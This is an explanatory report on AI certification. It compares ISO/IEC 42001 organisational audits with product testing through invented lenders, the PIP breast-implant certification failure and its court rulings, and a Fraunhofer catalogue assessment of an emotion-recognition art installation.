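| Which systems does it apply to? | List of models, test plans | Mortgages, but not yet car loans |
| Who applies it? | Job descriptions, interviews | A named analyst, with no deputy |
| What records exist? | Test reports, release log | Reports for seven of eight releases |
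| Did Alder act on failures? | Incident tickets, repeat tests | One failure, fixed and retested |

The auditor could report that Alder applies its limit to one of its two loan models, tested seven of the eight releases, and depends heavily on one person for the process. These findings are useful, and they are fairly reproducible because another auditor with the same files should also count seven reports.

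The record of a failed test may be the most informative. Suppose a new mortgage model had a gap of 3.1 points, which exceeded the lender's limit. The auditor can trace the failure from the test report to the ticket, the decision to block the release, and the repeat test. If the model went live anyway, the lender did not enforce its limit. A lender that has never recorded a failure is harder to assess, because its model may be excellent or its test may fail to detect problems.

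Records can also be misleading. An analyst could fill in a missing report the night before the audit, or calculate the gap the same wrong way every quarter. An auditor can catch some of these problems by comparing file dates with system logs or asking the analyst to demonstrate the calculation. However, an audit that only checked whether the reports existed would probably miss a consistent error in the code.

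The audit report can describe several levels of application, but the final decision is only whether to issue a certificate, so a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether Alder applied its limit perfectly or just well enough to pass.

### Two lenders with different limits

Birch, a second invented lender, allows the approval rates of the two groups to differ by up to 15 percentage points. Alder has since extended its limit to car loans and closed the gaps in its records. Both companies test every release, keep complete records and act when a model exceeds its company's limit. Their latest tests gave these results.

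| | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on the difference | 2 points | 15 points |
| Approved in group A, out of 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Approved in group B, out of 1,000 | 585 | 470 |
| Measured difference | 1.5 points | 13 points |
| Result under the lender's own limit | Pass | Pass |
| Follows its own procedure | Yes | Yes |
| Can obtain a certificate | Yes | Yes |

Birch's model would fail by a wide margin at Alder, which limits the difference to 2 points. To meet that limit, Birch would have to give loans to at least 110 more people from group B. But the auditor has to determine whether each lender follows its own limit, and both do.

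The lender with the stricter limit can even do worse in the audit. If Alder measured a difference of 3 points and did nothing, the auditor would have to report that Alder had broken its own rule, and Alder could lose its certificate if it still refused to act. Birch could keep its certificate with a difference of 13 points. A company that mainly wants to pass the audit therefore has a reason to choose a loose limit.

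The auditor can challenge Birch on some grounds. Birch must consider its legal obligations and assess the impact of its models on groups of people. If its impact assessment describes any difference above 5 points as serious harm, a limit of 15 points is hard to reconcile with the assessment, and the auditor should object. But if Birch's documents consistently support 15 points and its lawyers see no breach of the law, the standard has no lower number for the auditor to cite.

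Birch also may not be the less fair lender. The loan system in the earlier example had a difference of 16 points, yet it approved 90% of the people who would repay in both groups. Birch's groups may also differ in the share of applicants who would repay. To judge whether Birch is less fair, someone would have to examine whether the difference in approval rates is the right measure of fairness for these applicants.

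Less obviously, Alder's test is too small to show whether the difference between groups will stay within 2 points for future applicants. With 1,000 applicants per group, the 95% confidence interval around the measured difference of 1.5 points runs from about −2.8 to 5.8. To narrow the interval to 1 point on either side, Alder would need roughly 18,500 applicants per group. A good auditor might raise this under the standard's clause on monitoring and measurement. But if Alder's procedure only requires the measured difference to be below 2 points, Alder has followed it.

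A borrower from group B can learn from either certificate that the lender has made people responsible for its AI, keeps records and responds when a model breaks its rules. That could matter a great deal to someone who later disputes a refusal, because there should be a record to examine. However, the certificates don't help the borrower choose between the lenders. They don't include the limits of 2 and 15 points or the measured differences, and they aren't evidence that anyone outside the companies tested the models.

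### Who the auditors are and how long they need

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published a standard for the certification bodies that carry out these audits, ISO/IEC 42006 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*). It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems.

The final draft from January 2025 covers everyone who influences the result, including the person who reviews the application and selects the team, the auditors, and those who review the report and decide on the certificate. The auditors need to know about AI methods and tools, the relevant law, and the client's industry, products and processes. One person may not have all these skills, so the draft allows a team to cover them together. The expertise has to match the technology and its use, so a team that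 knows image recognition in hospitals would need to add someone who understands credit scoring before auditing Alder.

The draft explains most of these subjects further, but it lets the certification body define the criteria and the depth of knowledge. Two certification bodies could therefore send teams with rather different abilities to notice that Alder's sample is too small. ISO/IEC 42006 makes audits more consistent, but some of the discretion moves from the lender to the certification body.

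The draft is stricter about conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security or data protection, or on risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may teach public courses if they contain only generic, publicly available information. During an audit, it can point out that Alder's testing could be better, but it can't recommend a particular solution.

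A mandatory annex covers how to calculate audit time. The calculation starts from the number of people under the organisation's control who are involved in AI life-cycle processes, such as development and monitoring. The certification body then adjusts the time using a set of factors. Separate rules cover surveillance, recertification, organisations with several sites, and extensions of the scope. ISO/IEC kept the annex and several pages of worked examples in the published version.

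Counting people makes sense for an audit of an organisation, because the auditor spends much of the time interviewing them and reading their records. Headcount is a much weaker guide to how much harm the AI could do. If Alder and Birch each have ten people working on AI, the calculation starts from the same number for both, even if Alder decides on 5,000 loans a year and Birch on five million. The adjustment factors may then account for some of this difference.

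### How real certificates state their scope

When Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate in November 2024, it listed four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several companies; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which converts speech to text. Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, was not on the list, so customers of that service could not rely on the certificate.

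A lender that builds a loan model on Amazon Bedrock can't rely on AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its own work. The certificate covers how AWS manages Bedrock, but the lender decides which applicants' data to use and where to set the approval threshold. The lender would need its own management system, and probably its own tests.

In January 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, announced its certification in broader terms, as covering the company's AI management system. This description is closer to what the auditor examines, but a reader could more easily mistake the certificate for an assurance about each Claude model. In both cases, the scope marks the boundary of the management system. AWS's scope marks it by naming products, which doesn't mean that those products passed a test.

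### Products and organisations

Mock and colleagues separate two perspectives that people often mix up. The product perspective concerns whether the AI system has the right technical properties, such as robustness, while the organisational perspective concerns whether the company has the roles, processes and resources to achieve those properties and keep them under control. They conclude that a certified management system helps and can serve as a basis, but is not enough to assure the trustworthiness of the AI system itself.

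This conclusion is based on an unpublished 2021 working draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft sponsored the study, and Fraunhofer IAIS belonged to the German committee that follows the standard's development. The researchers were therefore well informed but not entirely detached, and their analysis is worth checking against the final text.

Mock and colleagues found that the draft standard covered the technical subjects only in controls, which they described as recommendations. In the published standard, however, the list of controls and the guidance on implementing them are both normative annexes, so they are part of the standard proper. This gives the controls more weight, although an organisation can still exclude one if it justifies the decision. The study also called for a certification scheme, and ISO/IEC 42006 has since supplied much of what was missing.

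The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting the AI-specific parts of the AI Act's quality management requirements. Mock and colleagues had thought, when the Act was still a proposal, that a management system based on the draft standard would satisfy those parts.

The published ISO/IEC 42001 standard specifies requirements for a management system "within the context of an organization" and leaves the organisation to set the criteria for its products. Mock and colleagues argued that a management standard neither could nor should contain enough detail to certify products, since the right metrics and target values depend on the use. Leaving out this detail is reasonable as long as another standard supplies it.

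### The case for certifying the organisation

A management certificate can suit a system that keeps changing better than a product test can. If Alder retrains its mortgage model every quarter, it will use twelve versions during the three years of its certificate. The certificate covers the procedure that Alder is supposed to apply to all twelve. A product assessment, according to Mock and colleagues, is valid only for the system as it was when assessed.

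The problem is worse when another company owns parts of the system. A cloud provider might update a component every few weeks without telling the lender much about what changed. A one-off product test can't account for these updates, but a lender with a good management system would at least have someone responsible for tracking them and deciding when to test again.

A test also achieves little unless the organisation acts on the result. Suppose a laboratory tells Alder that its approval rates now differ by 6 points. Someone has to receive the report, understand it and have the authority to withdraw the model, even if that reduces sales. An auditor can check whether such a person exists and how they responded to the last report.

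These are good arguments for auditing the organisation, but not for replacing tests with audits. A lender that reliably follows its process will apply a poor criterion to all twelve versions. Mock and colleagues therefore suggest linking the two kinds of certificate. A product certificate for a critical system could require a certified management system, or a company with such a system could have its product checked less often. The final draft from ISO/IEC allows for this by letting a product certification scheme use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate work. Alder could then have an outside laboratory test the mortgage model once a year, against criteria that somebody would still have to choose, and rely on the management system for the releases in between.

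### How buyers might misread it

The main objection to management certificates is that people may treat them as evidence about the product. This is close to what happened with the French company PIP, which sold unsafe breast implants while holding a certificate for its quality system. A hospital buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" in a brochure could easily assume that somebody has checked the diagnostic model.

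*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from the Digital Trust Council, argues that existing credentials give buyers too little information. It rates ten instruments for governing AI, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. Four of the ten illustrate this problem.

| Instrument | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Life cycle | Market signal |
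| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| HELM Safety, a language-model benchmark | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |

ISO/IEC 42001 provides stronger independent assurance than the HELM Safety benchmark but is weaker on measurement. This is consistent with the standard applying to organisations and the benchmark to products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that a system could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 without measurably benefiting its users.

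The ratings come from desk research and involve a lot of judgment. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also argue for a new kind of certification based on real-world outcomes, which gives them a reason to emphasise what current instruments lack. Rating the market signal of ISO/IEC 42001 as "None" seems harsh, because a customer can already require the certificate in a contract. The paper describes how corporate buyers did this with SOC 2, a voluntary security audit, until suppliers practically had to have it. The rating is easier to defend if a market signal has to help buyers compare how well products work, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not do.

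There is less evidence on whether buyers misunderstand the certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise in responsible AI, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. This suggests that even professional investors would struggle to assess the practices behind a certificate, but it doesn't show how many misread one.

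Even buyers who understand the certificate perfectly can't use it to tell which certified product is better. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the AI market to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so won't pay extra for quality. Alder may spend a lot to keep its difference below 2 points. If borrowers see the same certificate at both lenders, Alder earns nothing for the effort, and its managers may consider switching to Birch's limit.

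A simple improvement would be for lenders to publish the criterion and the latest result next to the certificate. Borrowers could then see the figures of 2 and 15 points, though they would still need to know whether the lenders had measured the same thing. But companies may not do this voluntarily, because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, a company that documents its weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, while a company that discloses little avoids that risk. Alder might be happy to advertise its limit, but Birch could display the same certificate without disclosing its own.

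## When audits passed a factory whose product was unsafe

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, had a certified quality system from October 1997 until 2010. For more than seven of those years, it filled many implants with an industrial silicone gel that no certifier had approved. Auditors working for TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, visited about once a year, and TÜV renewed the certificate three times. According to DW's *PIP breast implant scandal enters next phase* (2018), up to 400,000 women worldwide may have received PIP implants.

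French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010. It could inflame tissue, and the implants were at risk of rupturing early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation the same month. Courts later convicted its managers of fraud and sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

### What TÜV Rheinland had to assess

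Under Directive 93/42, the EU law of the time, a manufacturer of high-risk devices had to hire a notified body before it could put the CE mark on its products. A notified body is a certifier that a member state has designated, and the manufacturer chooses which one. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) sets out what the directive required of TÜV.

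TÜV had three tasks. It audited PIP's quality system for designing, making and inspecting implants. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also examined the design dossier, which described the implant and its materials. Finally, it had to check periodically that PIP still followed the approved system.

In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that it "never tested the implants" and certified the quality management system, as the rules required. This account omits its second task, which was certifying the design. In March 2004, TÜV issued a certificate for a design whose dossier specified a gel from the American supplier Nusil, but it never opened an implant to check whether it contained the approved gel.

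PIP's product received more outside scrutiny than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit involves, because that audit doesn't require anyone to certify the design of a lender's model.

### How the gel went undetected

According to the facts a German court sent to the Court of Justice, TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, and PIP knew about all of them in advance. TÜV counted thirteen audits over the whole relationship, on average 11.5 months apart. The notice gave PIP's employees time to hide the containers of unapproved gel. The company also deleted purchases of that gel from its computer records and showed the auditors design files, batch documents and production instructions that all referred to the approved gel.

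But PIP didn't alter its records of approved gel, and they didn't match its production. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, relies heavily on this mismatch. PIP's purchases from Nusil fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none of the approved gel. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain the gel, which would have required six tonnes if each implant held 300 grams.

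TÜV objected that this comparison was much harder than it looked. PIP made several kinds of implant and bought seven other silicone gels from Nusil. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for the right gel, work out how many implants needed it, and adjust for old stock and cancelled orders. This is a reasonable defence for missing a 10% shortfall, but a much weaker one for missing a year without any purchases, because PIP would have needed a full year's supply in storage after two years of falling orders. The French judges added that simply asking Nusil how much it had delivered would have settled the matter.

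The second ruling of the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), says the auditors also found significant and recurrent deviations from the approved quality system in sterilisation and complaint handling. At one point they could not check a complaints database that PIP had created in 2006. They nevertheless recommended that PIP keep its certificate.

TÜV argued that PIP had corrected each deviation and that none of them concerned the gel. The Paris appeal court rejected this defence, and the Cour de cassation accepted the appeal court's reasoning. The judges thought that the auditors had played down what they found and that the accumulation of problems mattered, even if PIP had closed each one. An auditor who asks only whether last year's findings are closed could easily miss such a pattern.

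The auditors' independence was also in question. TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company that carried out most of the audits as a subcontractor, had done business with PIP since 1997. The Paris court found that the company had gradually grown closer to PIP and had helped set the notified body's fee.

TÜV argued that the data on patient complaints looked normal for years. Citing a report by the French health authorities, it put the cumulative rupture rate at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, about average for silicone implants, with an increase only at the end of 2009. The Cour de cassation didn't need to decide this point because the purchasing records were enough. If TÜV's figures are right, an auditor who relied on reported harm would have had little reason to suspect the gel until seven years after the fraud began.

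### When an auditor has to look further

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In case C-219/15, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of a notified body.

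The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. Under the directive, it only "may" pay unannounced visits and carry out tests during them. But the judges imposed "a duty to be alert", which required the notified body to take all the steps necessary to do its job if there was evidence that a device might not comply. Otherwise, they reasoned, it could ignore the evidence and keep the certificate in place, which would make its obligations meaningless.

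They also held that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients. National law determined whether patients could claim damages from a negligent notified body.

Under this rule, a notified body must examine the records if it has evidence of a problem, but that evidence may be in the records. A German appeal court had already found that regular, announced visits were enough because TÜV had no reason to suspect PIP. After the EU ruling, the Federal Court of Justice decided against Schmitt in June 2017. According to TÜV Rheinland, German courts had dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions by November 2023, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims.

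The French courts accepted the same EU rule but reached a different result, largely because the facts before them were different. The German court had told the Court of Justice that TÜV never inspected business records. In the French criminal investigation, however, auditors said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit, and the French judges found that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department between 2004 and 2009. The auditors therefore didn't need a prior suspicion to open the records, because they were already looking at them. The missing gel was evidence that should have led them to make an unannounced visit.

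### How the French cases ended

The French litigation took a decade to settle whether TÜV was at fault.

| Date | Court | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable, with €3,000 for each claimant |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Toulon ruling overturned |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling annulled, case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in a second case | TÜV liable to more than 13,000 women |
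| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault upheld, open questions sent to Lyon |

The first three steps appear in a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the Aix court again set €3,000 for each claimant. In February 2023, the same court set higher awards for a group of 13 women, between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, according to their lawyers, quoted in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

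In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance, but sent part of the dispute back because both appeal courts had contradicted themselves about dates. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, although it had found that the fraud began only at the end of 2002 and that the mismatch should have come to light at the November 2004 audit. The Paris court erred the other way, requiring an unannounced visit only from September 2006 although it had found that the auditors could see the 2004 shortfall in the accounts.

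The finding of fault is therefore final, but the May 2023 rulings left the Lyon appeal court to decide the period of liability, and so the damages. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that Lyon's judgments could be appealed. The Cour de cassation has since kept to its position. *Product Liability and Safety* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) cites two further rulings from 2024 under which the certifier could be liable for not carrying out inspections that might have exposed the defect.

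TÜV also stresses, correctly, that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. This is compatible with the civil rulings, because the French judges concluded that more careful auditors would have noticed the deception.

The Paris case also provides some evidence of how people interpret certificates. Its claimants included women and distributors outside the EU, and TÜV argued that it owed them nothing because the CE mark had no legal force there. The Paris court answered that people outside the EU trust the mark too, because they take it to mean the product has gone through strict checks, and the Cour de cassation agreed. Distribution contracts also listed the mark as a product characteristic.

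### Surprise visits and product samples

The EU changed the auditing practice before most of these rulings. In its *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013), the European Commission asked notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers and to suppliers of crucial components or whole devices. A recommendation isn't binding, but the Commission also asked member states, when deciding on a notified body's designation, to consider whether it was ready to make such visits. A body that refused could therefore lose its right to certify devices.

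According to EUbusiness, the new measures required notified bodies to carry out random, unannounced factory audits and check adequate samples from production during each one. Where swapping or adulterating a raw material could create risks, as in the PIP case, they also had to check that the quantity of finished products matched the amount of the crucial material purchased, a comparison that would have exposed PIP in 2004.

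The notified bodies then had to decide how often to make unannounced visits. NBRG (2015), a group of notified bodies, published a method for estimating the frequency from the device's risk class and the results of earlier inspections, while keeping the visits unpredictable. It also gave guidance on testing products during the visits. The Medical Device Regulation, which has since replaced the directive, made unannounced audits mandatory.

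Sampling works well against this kind of fraud because the design dossier specified the gel, so a laboratory can compare the gel in an implant with a reference sample of the approved one. The laboratory doesn't have to decide how safe a breast implant should be, because whoever approved the design already decided that. Two laboratories that test the same implant should also agree, at least if its gel differs clearly from the approved one.

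The sample can be fairly small if the fraud is large. Suppose an auditor picks implants at random and the laboratory always recognises the wrong gel. If half the implants contain it, a sample of five will include at least one of them 97% of the time. If only a tenth contain it, a sample of five will include at least one 41% of the time, and a sample of thirty will do so 96% of the time. But a manufacturer that knows the date of the visit can put only good implants on the shelf, so the test is much more useful when the visit is a surprise.

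### Whether certified organisations do better

PIP is a single case, and it became famous because the audits failed. It proves that a factory with a certified quality system can make a dangerous product for years, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens or whether certification helps on average.

Researchers have studied the second question for ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation manages its work. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certification was associated with lower emissions. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that the benefit depended on how fully a facility implemented the standard.

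These findings are consistent with each other. If some certified plants follow their procedures every day and others mainly before an audit, certified plants could improve on average even if the second group improves little. The certificate would then give a customer only weak evidence about any particular plant.

Cleaner companies may be more willing to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified plants could overstate the standard's effect. Researchers have to separate that effect from differences that existed before certification, for example by comparing the change in each plant's emissions after certification with the trend at similar plants that never sought it.

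Repeating this research for ISO/IEC 42001 would be harder. Researchers can measure pollution in tonnes at both certified and uncertified plants, but to study lenders they would first have to choose a measure of fairness, and the result could depend on that choice. If certified lenders had smaller gaps in approval rates but refused more people who would have repaid, one researcher could report an improvement and another a decline.

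### What carries over to AI

Some of the checks that would have caught PIP have close equivalents for AI, as the example of the mortgage model shows.

| Question | At PIP | At a lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this the approved product? | Compare the gel in an implant with the approved gel | Compare the model in use with the version that was tested |
| Do the records agree? | Compare gel purchased with implants made | Compare releases in the server logs with test reports |
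| Is the product good enough? | Test against the approved specification | No agreed limit on the difference in approval rates |

The analogy holds best in the first two rows. If Alder's test reports cover eight releases and its cloud provider's logs show eleven, the discrepancy is equivalent to the missing gel. Comparing the two records works because Alder doesn't control both.

An announced audit has the same weakness in both industries. A lender could run a more careful model during the week of the audit and switch back afterwards. To detect this, an assessor could take a random set of recent decisions without notice and rerun the same applications through the tested version. If the results differ by more than the system's normal random variation, the lender is using something other than the tested version. Auditor payment is also a concern in both industries, because lenders, like factories,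 choose and pay their own certification bodies.

PIP's implants differed from one another, so an auditor needed several. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so one copy is enough to establish which version it is. But the model's treatment of applicants varies, so the assessor needs a sample of applications, and someone has to decide which applicants the sample should represent.

The analogy fails in the third row. PIP lied about its product, which makes the implant case more alarming, but a test could expose the lie by comparing the implant with the dossier. Birch, the lender with the loose limit, truthfully says that it allows a difference of 15 percentage points, and its model has a difference of 13. An auditor who arrived unannounced, took any sample and reran every test would find that everything matched Birch's documents.

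The lack of a specification would also make it harder to hold an AI auditor to the duty in the EU ruling. TÜV had to act on evidence that an implant might not meet the directive's requirements, and a year without approved gel was such evidence. Suppose an auditor learns that a loan model refuses 10% of the people who would repay. If the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and no standard gives a figure, the auditor can't easily tell whether this is a warning sign, and a court would find it hard to say the auditor should have known.

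## An assessment catalogue applied to an emotion-recognition system

If no standard specifies how good an AI system must be, the developer can propose a criterion and defend it to an assessor. The AI Assessment Catalogue, a long questionnaire from Fraunhofer IAIS, the German institute that also studied management systems, works this way. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, it examines a particular AI system, and the evidence includes test results. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) applies the catalogue to software that reads emotions from faces and concludes that the software passed. The paper includes enough figures for others to examine that conclusion.

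### How the catalogue works

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the developer estimates how much damage a failure could do and rates the need for protection as low, medium or high. Automated lending rates high for fairness because it controls access to an essential service, while software that guesses a person's age from a photo rates medium. The developer can skip any dimension rated low. Reliability always rates at least medium, because if a program's errors did no damage, it could be replaced by one that gives random outputs.

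Each dimension contains several risk areas. Reliability, for example, covers ordinary inputs, disturbed inputs such as noisy images, inputs the system was never meant to handle, the system's estimates of its own uncertainty, and changes over time. For each area, the developer describes what could go wrong, sets objectives and turns them into criteria. A measurable criterion needs a metric and a "target interval", the range of acceptable values. The developer then documents the safeguards and test results and argues that the system meets the criteria. An assessor judges whether this argument is plausible and complete, and can run independent tests for greater assurance.

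The catalogue suggests many metrics, but Poretschkin and colleagues deliberately set no target values because the right values depend on the application. A system that misses a target doesn't automatically fail. The developer records the shortfall, and the assessor weighs it when judging the whole dimension and then the system. A shortfall may be acceptable if it is within reasonable limits and the developer can plausibly show that a trade-off makes it unavoidable.

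This gives an assessor more grounds to object than the management standard does. Birch, the invented lender with the loose limit, would have to explain in writing why a difference of 15 percentage points suits its applicants, and the assessor could reject a poor explanation. But the catalogue, like the management standard, gives the assessor no number with which to challenge a decent explanation.

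*Evaluation methods and frameworks* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2024) compares the catalogue with six similar frameworks. It concludes that only applying such frameworks to many different systems would show whether they contain the right amount of detail. The emotion-recognition study by Waxnegger and Kowald, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, is one such application.

### A verdict from documents alone

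The emotion-recognition system is part of RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. Visitors watch a film about a riot while a webcam records their faces. The software classifies each visitor's expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, which determines how the film continues. The EU's AI Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk and, since February 2025, has banned it in workplaces and education except for medical or safety purposes.

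Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, first assessed RIOT from its public documentation, which included articles, videos and published test results. They rated the need for protection as low for transparency and for safety and security, and as medium for the other four dimensions. They then examined reliability and found that the system "performs well enough within its defined scope" but needed more documentation and robustness tests. They also examined fairness and found that the system was not certifiable on that dimension, partly because the documentation defined neither a metric nor the groups to compare.

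The original developers had moved on, so nobody could fix these problems. For the 2026 study, the researchers rebuilt the software, first as a copy of the original and then as an improved version. They assessed reliability and fairness again but did not have time to assess data protection or autonomy and control. Their verdict therefore covers only two of the four dimensions the catalogue requires for this system.

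### 54% accurate and 27% confident

The copy chose the correct emotion for 53.88% of the validation images, which is mediocre but clearly better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four emotions. "Correct" means that the software's answer matched the label in the dataset, which may not be what the person in the photo felt.

The software also gives each emotion a probability, and the highest of the four is its confidence. The copy's confidence was only about 27%. To measure how evenly the software spread its probabilities, Autischer and colleagues calculated the entropy:

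H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Entropy is 0 when one emotion has all the probability. It reaches its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.386, when each of the four emotions has 25%. The copy's entropy was 1.38, so its probabilities were close to those of a random guess. Probabilities of 27%, 25%, 24% and 24%, for example, give an entropy of 1.385.

But the model's choices were much better than guesses. It was right 54% of the time with 27% confidence, so it was underconfident, which is a different fault from being unable to tell the emotions apart. Autischer and colleagues conclude that such a model isn't dependable, but its low confidence may simply result from how they trained it.

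They used a "cosine" loss, a measure of error that depends on the proportions between the model's four output numbers and ignores their overall size. It scores outputs of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 the same as outputs of 3, 0, 0 and 0. The softmax formula, the usual way to turn outputs into probabilities, raises *e* to the power of each output and divides each result by the total. If the researchers used it, the software would choose the same emotion in both cases, but its confidence would be 27% (1.105 divided by 4.105) for the small outputs and 87% for the large ones.

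The copy's low confidence could therefore be largely due to the scale of its outputs. The catalogue lists a standard correction, temperature scaling, which multiplies all the outputs by the same factor. This would have made the copy more confident without improving any of its predictions.

### What testing can reveal

One of the study's three research questions was what technical testing reveals that an assessment of documents can miss. The main example is RIOT's low confidence, which Autischer and colleagues found just by running the copy. Nobody could have calculated it from what RIOT's developers had published, which was accuracy figures and tables of which emotions the software confused.

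They also examined the training images, which came without any information about the people in them. They added labels using FairFace, a program that estimates race, gender and age from a photo. The images were heavily skewed towards Caucasian faces. The researchers could not have assessed fairness without these labels, but the results depend partly on FairFace's estimates.

An assessor can still tell from the documentation that a test is missing. The catalogue requires the developer either to choose a metric for the quality of the system's confidence estimates or to explain why the system doesn't need such estimates. If the documentation contains neither, the assessor can identify the gap without running the system, but measuring the quality of the confidence estimates requires testing.

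The evidence about RIOT itself is weaker, because the researchers tested their copy and not the installed model. Their first paper reported about 15,600 trainable parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) for the original design, while the copy has about 1,700. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that the copy may behave differently and call the substitution a pragmatic compromise. That is reasonable for their aim of studying how an assessment works, but it doesn't show whether visitors to RIOT ever used a model with 27% confidence.

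### Is the improved version overconfident?

The improved version has a larger network and was trained on a third dataset of faces as well as the original two. The researchers also altered its training images to simulate poor light, noise and head coverings.

| | Copy of the original | Improved version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
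| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The researchers measured the 14-point gain in accuracy using different images for each model. They tested the copy on validation images from the original two datasets, and the improved version on test images from a collection that included the third dataset and only half of the original calm faces. The improved version is probably better, given how much they changed, but some of the gain may come from the difference in images.

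Autischer and colleagues also count the higher confidence and lower entropy as improvements in reliability, but neither number measures whether the predictions are right. A program that labelled every face as angry with 100% confidence would have an entropy of 0, the best possible score, even though it couldn't distinguish one emotion from another.

A better criterion is calibration, or how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. One way to test this is to group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The catalogue includes a metric based on this comparison, the expected calibration error, but Autischer and colleagues don't report it or any other calibration metric.

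The 78.7% figure can't replace it, because they don't say which predictions the figure covers. If it is the average over all predictions, the model's confidence is about 10.5 percentage points higher than its accuracy. That would suggest overconfidence, which Poretschkin and colleagues warn is common in neural networks.

If the average covers only correct predictions, the model could be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it makes half its predictions with 95% confidence and half with 41.4% confidence, and is right 95% and 41.4% of the time respectively. Its overall accuracy is then 68.2% and its average confidence when it is right is 78.7%, almost exactly the published figures. This reading is possible because the researchers described the copy's 27% as its confidence "even for correct predictions".

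One small piece of evidence suggests overconfidence. The improved model classified 78.75% of its training images correctly, which nearly matches its confidence of 78.7%. This would happen if the model were as confident about new faces as it was accurate on its training images, but it could also be a coincidence.

### Who decided what was good enough

The improved version passed on reliability because its accuracy of 68.19% exceeded the 60% minimum. Autischer and colleagues don't say where this minimum came from or whether they chose it before seeing the results. With a minimum of 50%, the copy would have passed too, and with 70%, the improved version would have failed.

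A minimum of 60% may be sensible for an art installation, where a mistake only sends the film in a different direction. But the catalogue requires the developer to justify that minimum in detail, and the paper doesn't do so.

Some of the robustness results also required judgement. Accuracy on blurred images was 54.89%, below the overall minimum, but Autischer and colleagues accepted this because the installation's operator can largely prevent blur. Accuracy stayed above 66% when they covered parts of the face in photos with rectangles to imitate hijabs, caps and hair. This is encouraging, but a rectangle only roughly approximates a real headscarf.

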